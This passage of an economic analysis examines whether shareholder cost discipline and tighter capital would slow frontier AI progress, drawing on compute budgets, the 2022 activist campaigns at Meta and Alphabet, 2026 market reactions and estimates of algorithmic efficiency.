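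Frey also assumes that enlarging today's models yields limited and mediocre results, so a developer would lose little by stopping. Diehl, in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, likewise thinks the industry needs a new architecture and that building bigger models will not produce one. The evidence since then is against them, because the jump in time horizons by February 2026 came from developers who were still building on the approach that Frey and Diehl wanted them to abandon. The more ordinary claim that scarcity encourages thrift is surely true, but how much capability thrift can produce is an empirical question.

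### Fewer developers with more chips each

Frontier capability depends on what the best-equipped developer can do, and the industry's total spending is only a rough guide to that. Suppose two developers with $5 billion of research compute each merge, and their investors cut the combined $10 billion to $6 billion. Total spending falls by 40 per cent, but the merged company has 20 per cent more research compute than either developer had alone. However, it may drop one of the two research programmes, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the work was duplicated.

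AI developers can use a competitor's chips without a merger. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with xAI, SpaceX's own AI developer.

The leading developers can also outbid everyone else for chips. Suppose the top five held half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which is probably more than they had. If each developer's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending is doing, while world supply tripled, they would absorb the whole supply in about two years and five months. Tight money shortens that period. If less building meant that world supply only doubled each year, they would absorb it all in one year. Epoch AI notes that scaling could then continue only if total construction sped up, which would be very hard when the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year.

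### Moving computation between uses

A developer's most flexible response to tighter money is to keep its chips and use them differently. How much it can change depends on how it divides computation among final training runs, experiments and inference.

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents shown to investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full 2024 research cost $2 billion. It added this to the training cost because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two, giving a total of about $5 billion for research and development.

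Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures multiply to about $130 million and the high figures to about $1.2 billion. All the final runs of that period cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of spending on research and development compute. These figures are all approximate because the reports relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

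Newer figures are less complete. For OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development, and elsewhere puts inference at about 40 per cent of compute. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute costs when they sold shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI has compiled these costs alongside Anthropic's. The last column below uses Denain and Wu's estimates, which cover slightly different periods.

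| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 26% | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9bn | no figure | about 40% | no figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% | no figure |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% | 23% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% | 12% |

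Final training runs account for the smaller share of the total wherever estimates exist. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' output. MiniMax fits that idea, but Z.ai doesn't. If they are right, a follower could give up experiments without losing much, while a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy.

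In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, with $5 billion for inference, $3.5 billion for experiments and $1.5 billion for final training. Its investors want $2 billion back.

| | Inference | Experiments | Final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $5.0bn | $3.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Cut shared evenly | $4.0bn | $2.8bn | $1.2bn |
| Inference spared | $5.0bn | $2.1bn | $0.9bn |
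| Inference and final training spared | $5.0bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |

Inference earns the revenue, so investors will probably want to spare it. Cutting the total budget by 20 per cent without touching inference would reduce research computation by 40 per cent. If managers also protect the final training run, because it produces the model they have promised to customers, computation for experiments would fall by 57 per cent.

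This counts against the redirection view, because investors who reward capability that sells may end up protecting this year's sales at the expense of next year's capability. It also undermines the hope of cheaper training, because researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments. Research becomes more exposed to cuts as a developer gains users. With OpenAI's 2024 split, the same 20 per cent cut would have taken only about 27 per cent of research and development compute.

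Defenders of the view can fairly answer that a single cut would cause a delay of only months. If research computation normally grows fourfold a year, it recovers from a 40 per cent cut in a little over four months and from a 57 per cent cut in a little over seven. Investors would have to hold the budget down year after year to cause the multi-year delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

A developer can also shrink its research without cutting spending. Anthropic's 2025 figures imply that each dollar of inference compute brought in about $1.67 of revenue. At that ratio, the hypothetical developer could move $2 billion of chips from research to serving customers and earn about $3.3 billion in revenue, which is better for its accounts than saving $2 billion. Its research computation would fall by the same 40 per cent, but the cut would not show up in its capital spending.

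Selling time on research chips works only if customers want more computing than they can get, and at present they do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the supply of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The temptation to sell is therefore strong. Shareholders who believe Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals unless AI takes over AI research should resist it, but a lender with a five-year loan has less reason to.

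More efficient serving could ease the financial pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold over the past year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power served about 1.8 times as much work. With that gain, the hypothetical developer could serve the same customers for $2.8 billion instead of $5 billion, saving slightly more than its investors asked for, but only if those customers' demand did not grow from the year before. So far, according to Axios, usage has risen faster than costs have fallen, and total spending has kept climbing. Some of the efficiency gain may also require newer chips, which a company under financial pressure would be slower to buy.

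OpenAI's GPT-5 is the closest example of reallocation. Its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI thinks commercial pressure probably left OpenAI too little time to scale up its newer training methods before the release. Total spending on research and development compute still rose, from about $5 billion to the projected $9 billion. Leicht reads the release as a turn towards making money from existing capability. If so, OpenAI made that turn without giving up its experiments. However, the pressure came from competitors, who give a company very different reasons to economise than a lender does.

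### Cheap chips after a glut

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI compute, argues that a developer can scale back training and research at short notice. The data centres that serve the world's users cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves, so their owners can't do the same. Nesov concludes that a slump would mostly hurt the cloud companies. They would have more chips than their customers needed, computation would become cheap, and the developers might neither gain nor lose much.

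Another writer replied that this would cushion developers. Rents could fall until they covered little more than electricity and upkeep. A developer could then trim its research, serve its remaining users at lower cost and wait for investors to come back. Meanwhile, researchers with cheap chips and less pressure to ship products might invent more efficient architectures.

Rents could fall a long way. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Even if the construction cost is spread over ten years, running costs are less than a fifth of the annual total, and the owner is better off accepting any rent above them than leaving the chips idle. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argued in 2024 that owners of AI chips lack pricing power. Nvidia's next chip was due to offer 2.5 times the performance for 25 per cent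 more money, or twice as much per dollar, which would push down rents for older chips. Sequoia expected investors to bear most of the harm and start-ups to benefit.

Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* discusses an older theory of this kind, in which speculators lose their money but leave useful infrastructure behind. Chips last perhaps five or six years, though, compared with decades for railways, so developers would have to use the cheap hardware quickly.

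In the hypothetical budget, the developer's research money fell from $5 billion to $3 billion. It could still buy as much research computing as before if computing rents fell by 40 per cent, and 20 per cent more if they fell by half.

That assumes the developer would pay the lower prices of a slump. But developers now sign long contracts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 20 years' worth at its third-quarter rate of spending, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's lease on Google's chips runs for five years. If contracts like these can't be renegotiated, a developer would keep paying boom-time prices through the slump and bear part of the loss that Nesov assigned to the cloud providers.

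Tight money does not by itself produce a glut of computation. A glut appears when customers want less than the industry has built. If investors stopped paying for data centres while demand kept growing, chips would become scarcer and more expensive, and the shortage of 2026 would get worse. Cheap computation would therefore help developers only in a slump that began with disappointing demand, when their own revenue would be falling too.

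### Where the two views part

Both views accept that a developer with less money will give something up. If companies respond to shareholder objections by letting research computation grow and trimming everything else, tighter money redirects the work. If they protect sales and let experiments shrink, the slowdown view is closer to the truth. It is also uncertain whether better algorithms can replace the chips that a smaller budget no longer buys, because finding better algorithms takes chips too. This matters less if somebody can still pay for both, so the outcome also depends on whose money runs out. A squeeze that ruined neoclouds and small laboratories could leave frontier work unaffected, but one that reached Alphabet would affect it.

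The remaining question is whether risk falls, and winning the argument about speed would not answer it.

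## What companies did when shareholders objected to spending

In the autumn of 2022, as technology shares fell, one hedge fund wrote to Meta and another to Alphabet, telling them to cut spending. Both companies are now among the largest spenders on AI, and enough time has passed to see what each one cut, what it kept and what became of its AI work. The disputes of 2026 involve much larger sums and haven't ended.

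### Meta after Altimeter's letter

Brad Gerstner, who runs the technology fund Altimeter, published an open letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 24 October 2022. Meta's shares had fallen about 63 per cent since January, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*. The blogger aeast (2023) reposted the full letter in *Time to Get Fit*. Gerstner wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20 per cent, reduce capital spending from $30 billion a year to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the "metaverse", its project to build immersive virtual worlds. He estimated that these steps would double free cash flow to $40 billion.

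Gerstner considered most of Meta's recent capital spending essential because it had gone into data centres and AI chips, and he wanted the company to keep investing aggressively in AI. He took this position five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Gerstner admired Meta's AI programme, but by requesting lower capital spending he was in effect asking for a smaller one. He guessed that Meta needed less than $10 billion a year to maintain its existing business. At least $20 billion was therefore going on expansion, much of it for AI, and cutting $5 billion could have shrunk that expansion by as much as a quarter.

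Two days after the letter, Meta forecast that its capital spending would rise to between $34 billion and $39 billion in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. It then laid off about 11,000 people in November and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023. It also lowered its spending forecast several times, partly because it was redesigning its data centres to suit AI, and it eventually spent $28 billion.

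Meta continued its AI work through the layoffs. It released Llama, its first widely used language model, in February 2023 and a successor in July. It also disbanded a small team that used AI to predict the structure of proteins, work that had scientific value but no obvious product. Meta's capital spending reached about $72 billion in 2025, and the company forecasts up to twice that for 2026.

Meta also kept funding the metaverse, although Gerstner had called the plan "super-sized and terrifying". The software company remio puts the project's cumulative losses at $83.6 billion by the end of 2025, with another $4 billion lost each quarter. That quarterly rate comes to $16 billion a year, more than three times the annual limit Gerstner proposed.

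Altimeter's letter should not be credited with Meta's cuts. Altimeter owned about 0.1 per cent of Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022), and Fox Business reported that Meta had begun slowing its hiring in May. NDTV reported that by November many technology companies were making deep staff cuts ahead of a possible downturn. aeast noticed that Zuckerberg's later remarks to investors resembled Gerstner's advice, but that could well be because both men were looking at the same share price.

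Shareholders complained again in April 2024, when Meta raised its forecast for AI spending and its shares fell. Meyer (2024) thought investors had good reason to be sceptical. Deutsche Bank, quoted in Sloan (2024), told clients to treat Meta's AI ambitions as a positive, because AI was improving the advertising that earns nearly all of Meta's money. This time Meta didn't cut back. It spent $39 billion that year, close to the top of its new forecast, and its advertising business was much healthier than in 2022.

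### Alphabet after TCI's letters

In November 2022, TCI, a London hedge fund with a $6 billion stake in Alphabet, wrote to the company's managers that "cost discipline is now required as revenue growth is slowing" (*Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs*, The Irish Times, 2022). The fund complained that Alphabet had too many employees and paid them too much.

SiliconANGLE's *Activist investor TCI urges Alphabet to reduce costs* (2022) reports that TCI wanted an operating margin of at least 40 per cent at Google Services, the division that includes search. TCI also wanted Alphabet to increase share buybacks and halve the roughly $6 billion lost each year by its "Other Bets", long-shot businesses such as Waymo, which makes self-driving cars.

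Alphabet had already said in October that it would cut hiring by more than half. In January 2023 it announced about 12,000 job losses, or 6 per cent of its workforce. TCI's founder, Christopher Hohn, wrote again the same day to ask for more cuts. *Rishi Sunak’s old hedge fund boss* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he wanted Alphabet to cut its workforce by around 20 per cent, to about 150,000, and to pay the remaining staff less. Alphabet had hired more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022, so its layoffs reversed less than half of that hiring.

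The companies' accounts show how much of each list the two funds got:

| What the fund asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta: cut staff costs by at least 20% | Staff numbers fell 23% from September 2022 to the end of 2023 |
| Meta: cut capital spending from $30bn to $25bn | $32bn in 2022, $28bn in 2023, $39bn in 2024 |
| Meta: spend at most $5bn a year on the metaverse | The division lost $16bn in 2023 |
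| Meta: double free cash flow to $40bn | $43bn in 2023 |
| Alphabet: reduce staff to about 150,000 | About 182,500 at the end of 2023 |
| Alphabet: 40% margin at Google Services | 35% in 2023, 40% in 2024 |
| Alphabet: halve the $6bn loss at Other Bets | $4.1bn in 2023, on a changed definition |
| Alphabet: buy back more than $60bn of shares a year | About $62bn in 2023 |

Part of the reduction in Other Bets' loss came from an accounting change. Until the end of 2022, the category included DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. From January 2023, Alphabet counted DeepMind among its central costs, explaining that AI had become important to the whole company. A manager who had followed TCI's advice mechanically a year earlier could have looked for savings at one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

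Alphabet instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023, and said the combined team would make faster progress with the backing of Google's computing power. TCI had not asked for the merger, and competition from OpenAI is a much more likely cause, since ChatGPT had by then alarmed Google's managers about the future of search. The merged lab released the first Gemini models that December.

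The merger left Alphabet with one main programme for large models instead of two. This resembles the consolidation that the redirection view predicts, though it happened inside one company. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $31 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024.

Neither case is a close precedent for 2026. In 2022 both companies still generated more cash than they spent on data centres, and they could please shareholders without cutting AI spending. Meta's free cash flow improved by nearly $25 billion in 2023, and lower capital spending accounted for only about $4 billion of that. Staff cuts can't save enough now. If each of the 12,000 people Alphabet laid off had cost $300,000 a year, roughly the median salary Hohn cited, the layoffs would have saved $3.6 billion a year. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 alone was minus $9.1 billion.

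### Alphabet's results in July and October 2026

On 22 July 2026, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time in at least a decade. The quarterly shortfall was $5.9 billion, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). Capital spending had risen from $36 billion in the first quarter to $45 billion in the second, when 60 per cent of it went on servers. Alphabet responded by raising its capital spending forecast for the year from $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

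Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, called its plans for earning a return "disciplined", and Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded what the company was investing. Alphabet's shares fell about 4 per cent in after-hours trading.

Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, made the same case in October. At a conference covered in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026), she said of investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late." Five days later, in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026), she responded to the investment bank's view that the boom would most likely end in massive destruction of American capital.

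Alphabet next reported results on 28 October, with capital spending of $51.4 billion against operating cash flow of $42.3 billion. Its shares fell nearly 13 per cent the next day, cutting its market value by more than $500 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). It was the shares' worst day since the company went public in 2004.

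But investors had other reasons to sell. Google's advertising revenue was $82 billion, below the $83.4 billion analysts had expected. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reported that growth in search revenue had slowed from 17 per cent to 12 per cent in one quarter. This was partly because AI Mode, Google's conversational search, earned less per query than ordinary search. Earnings per share were $2.12, compared with the roughly $3.01 expected, partly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on shares it owns in other companies.

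The two quarters suggest that revenue mattered a great deal. In July Alphabet raised its spending forecast and the shares fell 4 per cent. In October it left the forecast alone, and they fell three times as far. Cash flow was worse by October, and Ashkenazi warned that spending would rise further in 2027, so spending must have played some part. But it is hard to say how much of the $500 billion fall was a protest against AI investment and how much was worry about search advertising. Investors' reasons are clearer when a fund writes a letter, because it has to state what it wants.

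Alphabet left its spending forecast unchanged at $195 billion to $205 billion, but even the low end would require a record quarter. It had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend roughly $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

### Plans for 2027

None of the four largest buyers promised to spend less after the October results. Ashkenazi said Alphabet's capital spending would rise significantly in 2027 and promised details with the fourth-quarter results. Pichai called the budget "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise". Microsoft said its spending would accelerate, and Meta and Amazon were pressing ahead with their plans, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). Meta was also preparing to sell $95 billion of new shares.

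Alphabet had not cut back by early December either. A week after its worst day on the stock market, it announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia, including new AI data centres, as *15-Milliarden-Hammer* (2026) reported. On 2 December it announced a $17 billion data-centre campus in Georgia. BÖRSE ONLINE reported that the shares fell 2.6 per cent that day and linked the fall to investors' renewed worries about AI spending.

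The same article cited a Bloomberg report that Meta was close to two deals to rent computing power, one with Google Cloud and the other with Crux AI, a joint venture between Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. Each deal was possibly worth tens of billions of dollars. Such deals make capital spending a less reliable guide to AI work, because if Meta rents chips, its capital spending may level off while its computing power keeps growing.

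Lenders were more reluctant than the companies. *Wackelt der KI-Boom?* (2026) reported on 1 December that weak demand had forced the parties to a bond deal linked to Alphabet to reconsider. Subhani had already noted in November that investors' doubts were pushing up borrowing costs. Lenders who stay away withhold cash, so the bond deal is a better sign of financial pressure than a one-day fall in the share price, although one difficult sale is limited evidence.

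### The market on 14 September 2026

One trading day in September is better evidence that investor cost discipline could slow frontier AI than anything in the quarterly results. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on safety grounds, and Sam Altman and other AI leaders backed the idea. When markets opened on Monday, investors sold shares in AI chipmakers and bought shares in several of their customers.

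*Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that morning's prices, and *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) gives some of the closing figures.

| Share or index | Change | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% | morning | Roytburg |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | −5% to −6% | morning | Roytburg |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | close | Choe |
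| Amazon | about −1.6% | morning | Roytburg |
| Meta | about +1.4% | morning | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | morning | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | morning | Roytburg |
| SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder | −10.7% | close, Tokyo | Choe |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | close | Choe |

The split appears to have lasted all day. Technology shares in the S&P 500 closed down 1.67 per cent, while communication services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

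Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand as long as AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slows, he said, they can stop building and collect the income from the data centres they already own. Nvidia would lose orders because these companies would keep the money they now spend on its chips.

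Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. It would have been about $17 billion if the company had halved its capital spending, and $42.3 billion with no capital spending at all.

Luria compared this with Amazon, which slowed its warehouse expansion after the pandemic. Amazon's free cash flow went from minus $11.6 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2023. Its net capital spending fell by only about $10 billion, and most of the improvement came from higher operating cash flow as it made better use of what it had built. That supports Luria's point, but chips need replacing much sooner than warehouses, so the period of high free cash flow would be shorter.

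Stopping would also be harder than Luria's description suggests. Alphabet's October filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The commitments may not all be for data centres, but the total equals more than five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. A company with contracts on that scale would still be paying for some expansion long after deciding it had enough.

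Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued instead that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. Ives and Luria can both explain why Meta's shares rose, but they make opposite predictions about its spending. Six weeks later Meta was pressing ahead and preparing to raise more money, which is closer to what Ives expected. This isn't quite a fair test of Luria's prediction, which depended on a real slowdown that he doubted was happening. No laboratory had announced a halt to training, and he thought that either everyone would slow down or nobody would.

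Oil and interest rates were also moving prices that Monday. Brent crude closed at $105.68 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 per cent, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88 per cent. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable and borrowing more expensive, which helps explain why the market fell and why heavily indebted neoclouds suffered. They explain the split much less well, because they are no obvious reason to buy Alphabet while selling Nvidia.

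The gains among software companies are more informative. Adobe rose 5.3 per cent and Autodesk 7.8 per cent, after earlier falls caused by fears that AI-powered competitors would take their customers. Investors seem to have taken the possibility of slower AI progress seriously enough to pay more for the companies it would protect. Microsoft also sells a lot of software, so part of its rise may have been unrelated to savings on data centres.

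Some investors doubted that spending would fall. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that credible safety rules could make long-term AI investment easier to finance. Another investor wanted to see cancelled orders before believing in a slowdown. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) also described the short-lived sell-off after DeepSeek's model appeared in early 2025. Even after Monday's losses, the semiconductor index was up nearly 60 per cent for the year.

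If Luria is right, shareholders would reward the largest buyers for spending less once the race had slowed for some other reason. Cost discipline would then reinforce a slowdown that had already begun. Managers would be under pressure to return cash, so spending might not recover even if the safety concerns faded. People who want slower AI can fairly count this effect in their favour.

There is much less reason to think shareholders could start a slowdown. An investor who owns Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might do well if all four stopped building at the same time. But Alphabet's managers have to consider what happens if they stop and Microsoft doesn't. In October each company was still acting as if the others would keep building.

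### Looking for a programme that investors ended

It is hard to find a clear case of shareholders making a large company close or shrink its frontier programme. The closest candidate from 2026 is Amazon, which laid off employees in its artificial general intelligence division in July, according to The News International. But Amazon was still planning the largest capital budget of any company that year, and it might have made the layoffs for many reasons. The layoffs alone do not show that investors demanded them or that the division's work slowed.

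Smaller developers come closer to being cases where cost pressure slowed frontier work. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and trained models that competed with some of the best available. To continue, the company would have had to raise much more, and it had little revenue to show investors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's investors got their money back and the company turned to business customers. Its frontier programme ended, but many of the same researchers were soon building models at Microsoft, which had far more chips.

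The neoclouds may be next to cut back. Ma reports that their borrowing costs have risen sharply, while the market analyst Ed Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to still be able to raise money. Yardeni thinks scarcer capital would help the AI boom last, because investors would waste less of it.

The shortage of counter-cases is only partly reassuring. Closing a laboratory makes the news, but a company can move chips from research to paying customers without telling anyone. The record from 2022 to 2026 is therefore good evidence that large companies resist pressure to cut AI spending, but much weaker evidence of how they divide the computing power they buy.

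### Founders' votes

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet can't easily overrule management, because the founders control most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a similar class at Alphabet, which also has a class with one vote per share that ordinary investors can buy, and a class with no votes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and its founder owns 120 of them with ten votes each. The other 880 shares have one vote each. The founder owns 12 per cent of the company but casts 1,200 of the 2,080 votes, or 58 per cent, and would win even if every other shareholder voted for lower spending.

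TCI owned about 0.27 per cent of Alphabet, making it one of the 25 largest investors, according to Invezz (2022). In the invented company, that stake would carry about 0.13 per cent of the votes. Financialmarket.ro's *Alphabet is under pressure to axe the workforce and other costs* noted that a Reuters columnist called Alphabet a "quixotic" target for Hohn. That description is fair, given how few votes such a stake would carry.

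Railpen (2023), which manages pensions for British railway workers, complained that Alphabet's unequal voting rights insulate managers from shareholders' concerns. It said it would vote against two long-serving directors, including the chair, John Hennessy, but both kept their seats.

Founders with a majority of the votes can still choose to give way to other shareholders. Nobody could have outvoted Zuckerberg when shareholders objected to Meta's spending in 2022, but the company still cut more than a fifth of its staff. A low share price reduces a founder's wealth and makes it more expensive to keep researchers who take much of their pay in shares. But if the business is doing well, a founder with voting control can wait out the complaints, as Zuckerberg did in 2024.

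Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns less than a tenth of Amazon. Shareholders of either company could replace its directors, and a small fund can have a lot of influence if large funds agree with it. In 2013 Microsoft offered the fund ValueAct a seat on its board, although ValueAct owned less than 1 per cent of the company.

Fear of losing customers to competitors explains AI spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet better than voting rules do, since all four face it, though four companies are too few to settle the matter. If founders' votes were the main thing keeping spending high, Microsoft and Amazon should be the cautious ones. But Microsoft, which has positive free cash flow, plans to spend faster, and Amazon has the largest budget despite negative free cash flow. Voting rules would matter more if most shareholders wanted cuts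 and were prepared to replace directors to get them. They could try that at Amazon or Microsoft, but at Meta and Alphabet they would have to persuade the founders.

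## Whether cheaper training can replace larger budgets

If shareholders stopped a frontier developer's budget from growing, its researchers would still look for ways to get more out of each chip, and the chips would still improve. The developer could use those gains to reproduce last year's model for much less money, or it could advance the frontier by spending the same money on a model better than any before it.

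Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, uses "catch-up" to mean reproducing an existing capability with less computation. Researchers can measure this fairly easily by noting when a model first reached a capability and waiting for another to reach it with less computation. Progress at the frontier is much harder to measure because it requires knowing how well older methods would have done with today's computing power, and nobody pays to run those experiments.

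### Where the savings come from

A sparse model, usually called a mixture of experts, has many parts but uses only a few for each word, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. Developers improve training data by filtering out worthless text and choosing or generating text closer to the tasks the model should perform. Lower-precision arithmetic stores numbers with fewer digits, so a chip can process more of them per second. Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one.

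Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the computation. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and the usual accounting leaves out that computation. A developer at the frontier has no better model to distill unless it trains a larger one itself.

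Other changes in method do advance the frontier. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score has risen 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the new method seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in compute. But reasoning models use more computation per answer, so part of the cost has moved from training to inference.

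### What happens if the budget stays flat

How much money such gains could replace depends on how fast they arrive. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, and training budgets triple, effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year. If the budget stays flat and nothing else changes, it grows 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold.

Capability tends to rise by a similar step each time effective compute doubles, so its pace depends on the logarithm of compute growth. The logarithm of 4.2 is about 57 per cent of the logarithm of 12.6, so if compute grew 4.2-fold instead of 12.6-fold over the same period, capability would advance at about 57 per cent of its former pace, not a third. An advance that used to take 12 months would take about 21.

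This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with a flat budget. In the proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues, they would improve more slowly, because better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need chips. A flat budget would cut the growth of experimental compute from 4.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency growth would slow in proportion, to about 1.3-fold a year. The same 12-month advance would then take more than four years.

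| Yearly growth | Budget triples | Budget flat, algorithms unaffected | Budget flat, algorithms depend fully on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 3× | 1× | 1× |
| Computation per dollar | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 3× | 1.3× |
| Effective compute | 12.6× | 4.2× | 1.8× |
| Pace of progress | 100% | 57% | 23% |

The assumptions about money and hardware are close to recent history. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold. Using these figures changes the 57 per cent only to 54. But hardware gains come in bursts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For a year or two, a developer whose budget froze between chip generations would do worse than the table suggests.

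Existing capabilities would meanwhile keep getting cheaper. If a flat budget did not slow algorithmic progress, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would take about $240 million a year later and $57 million the year after that. A slowdown at the frontier could therefore be hard to notice from prices alone.

### Whether algorithms improve without more computation

The gap between 57 per cent and 23 per cent separates a minor slowdown from a serious one, and it depends on how closely algorithmic progress is tied to computation. Ho and others estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

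They first replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with older equivalents, one at a time. For each swap, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

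The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so they gave the same modest saving at every size.

Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both depends on the scale of training. At very small scale, the decade's algorithms produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than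 hardware did over the same period.

Researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and much of what looks like yearly algorithmic progress since then may come from developers moving to scales where its advantage over earlier architectures is larger. If a flat budget keeps a developer from scaling up, it stops getting those gains, even if its researchers are as inventive as before.

The extrapolation is bold because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. Small errors in the LSTM's measured slope become large across that range. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

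Patel and Han (2026) tested data as well as methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years, and trained each combination with the same small amounts of computation. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

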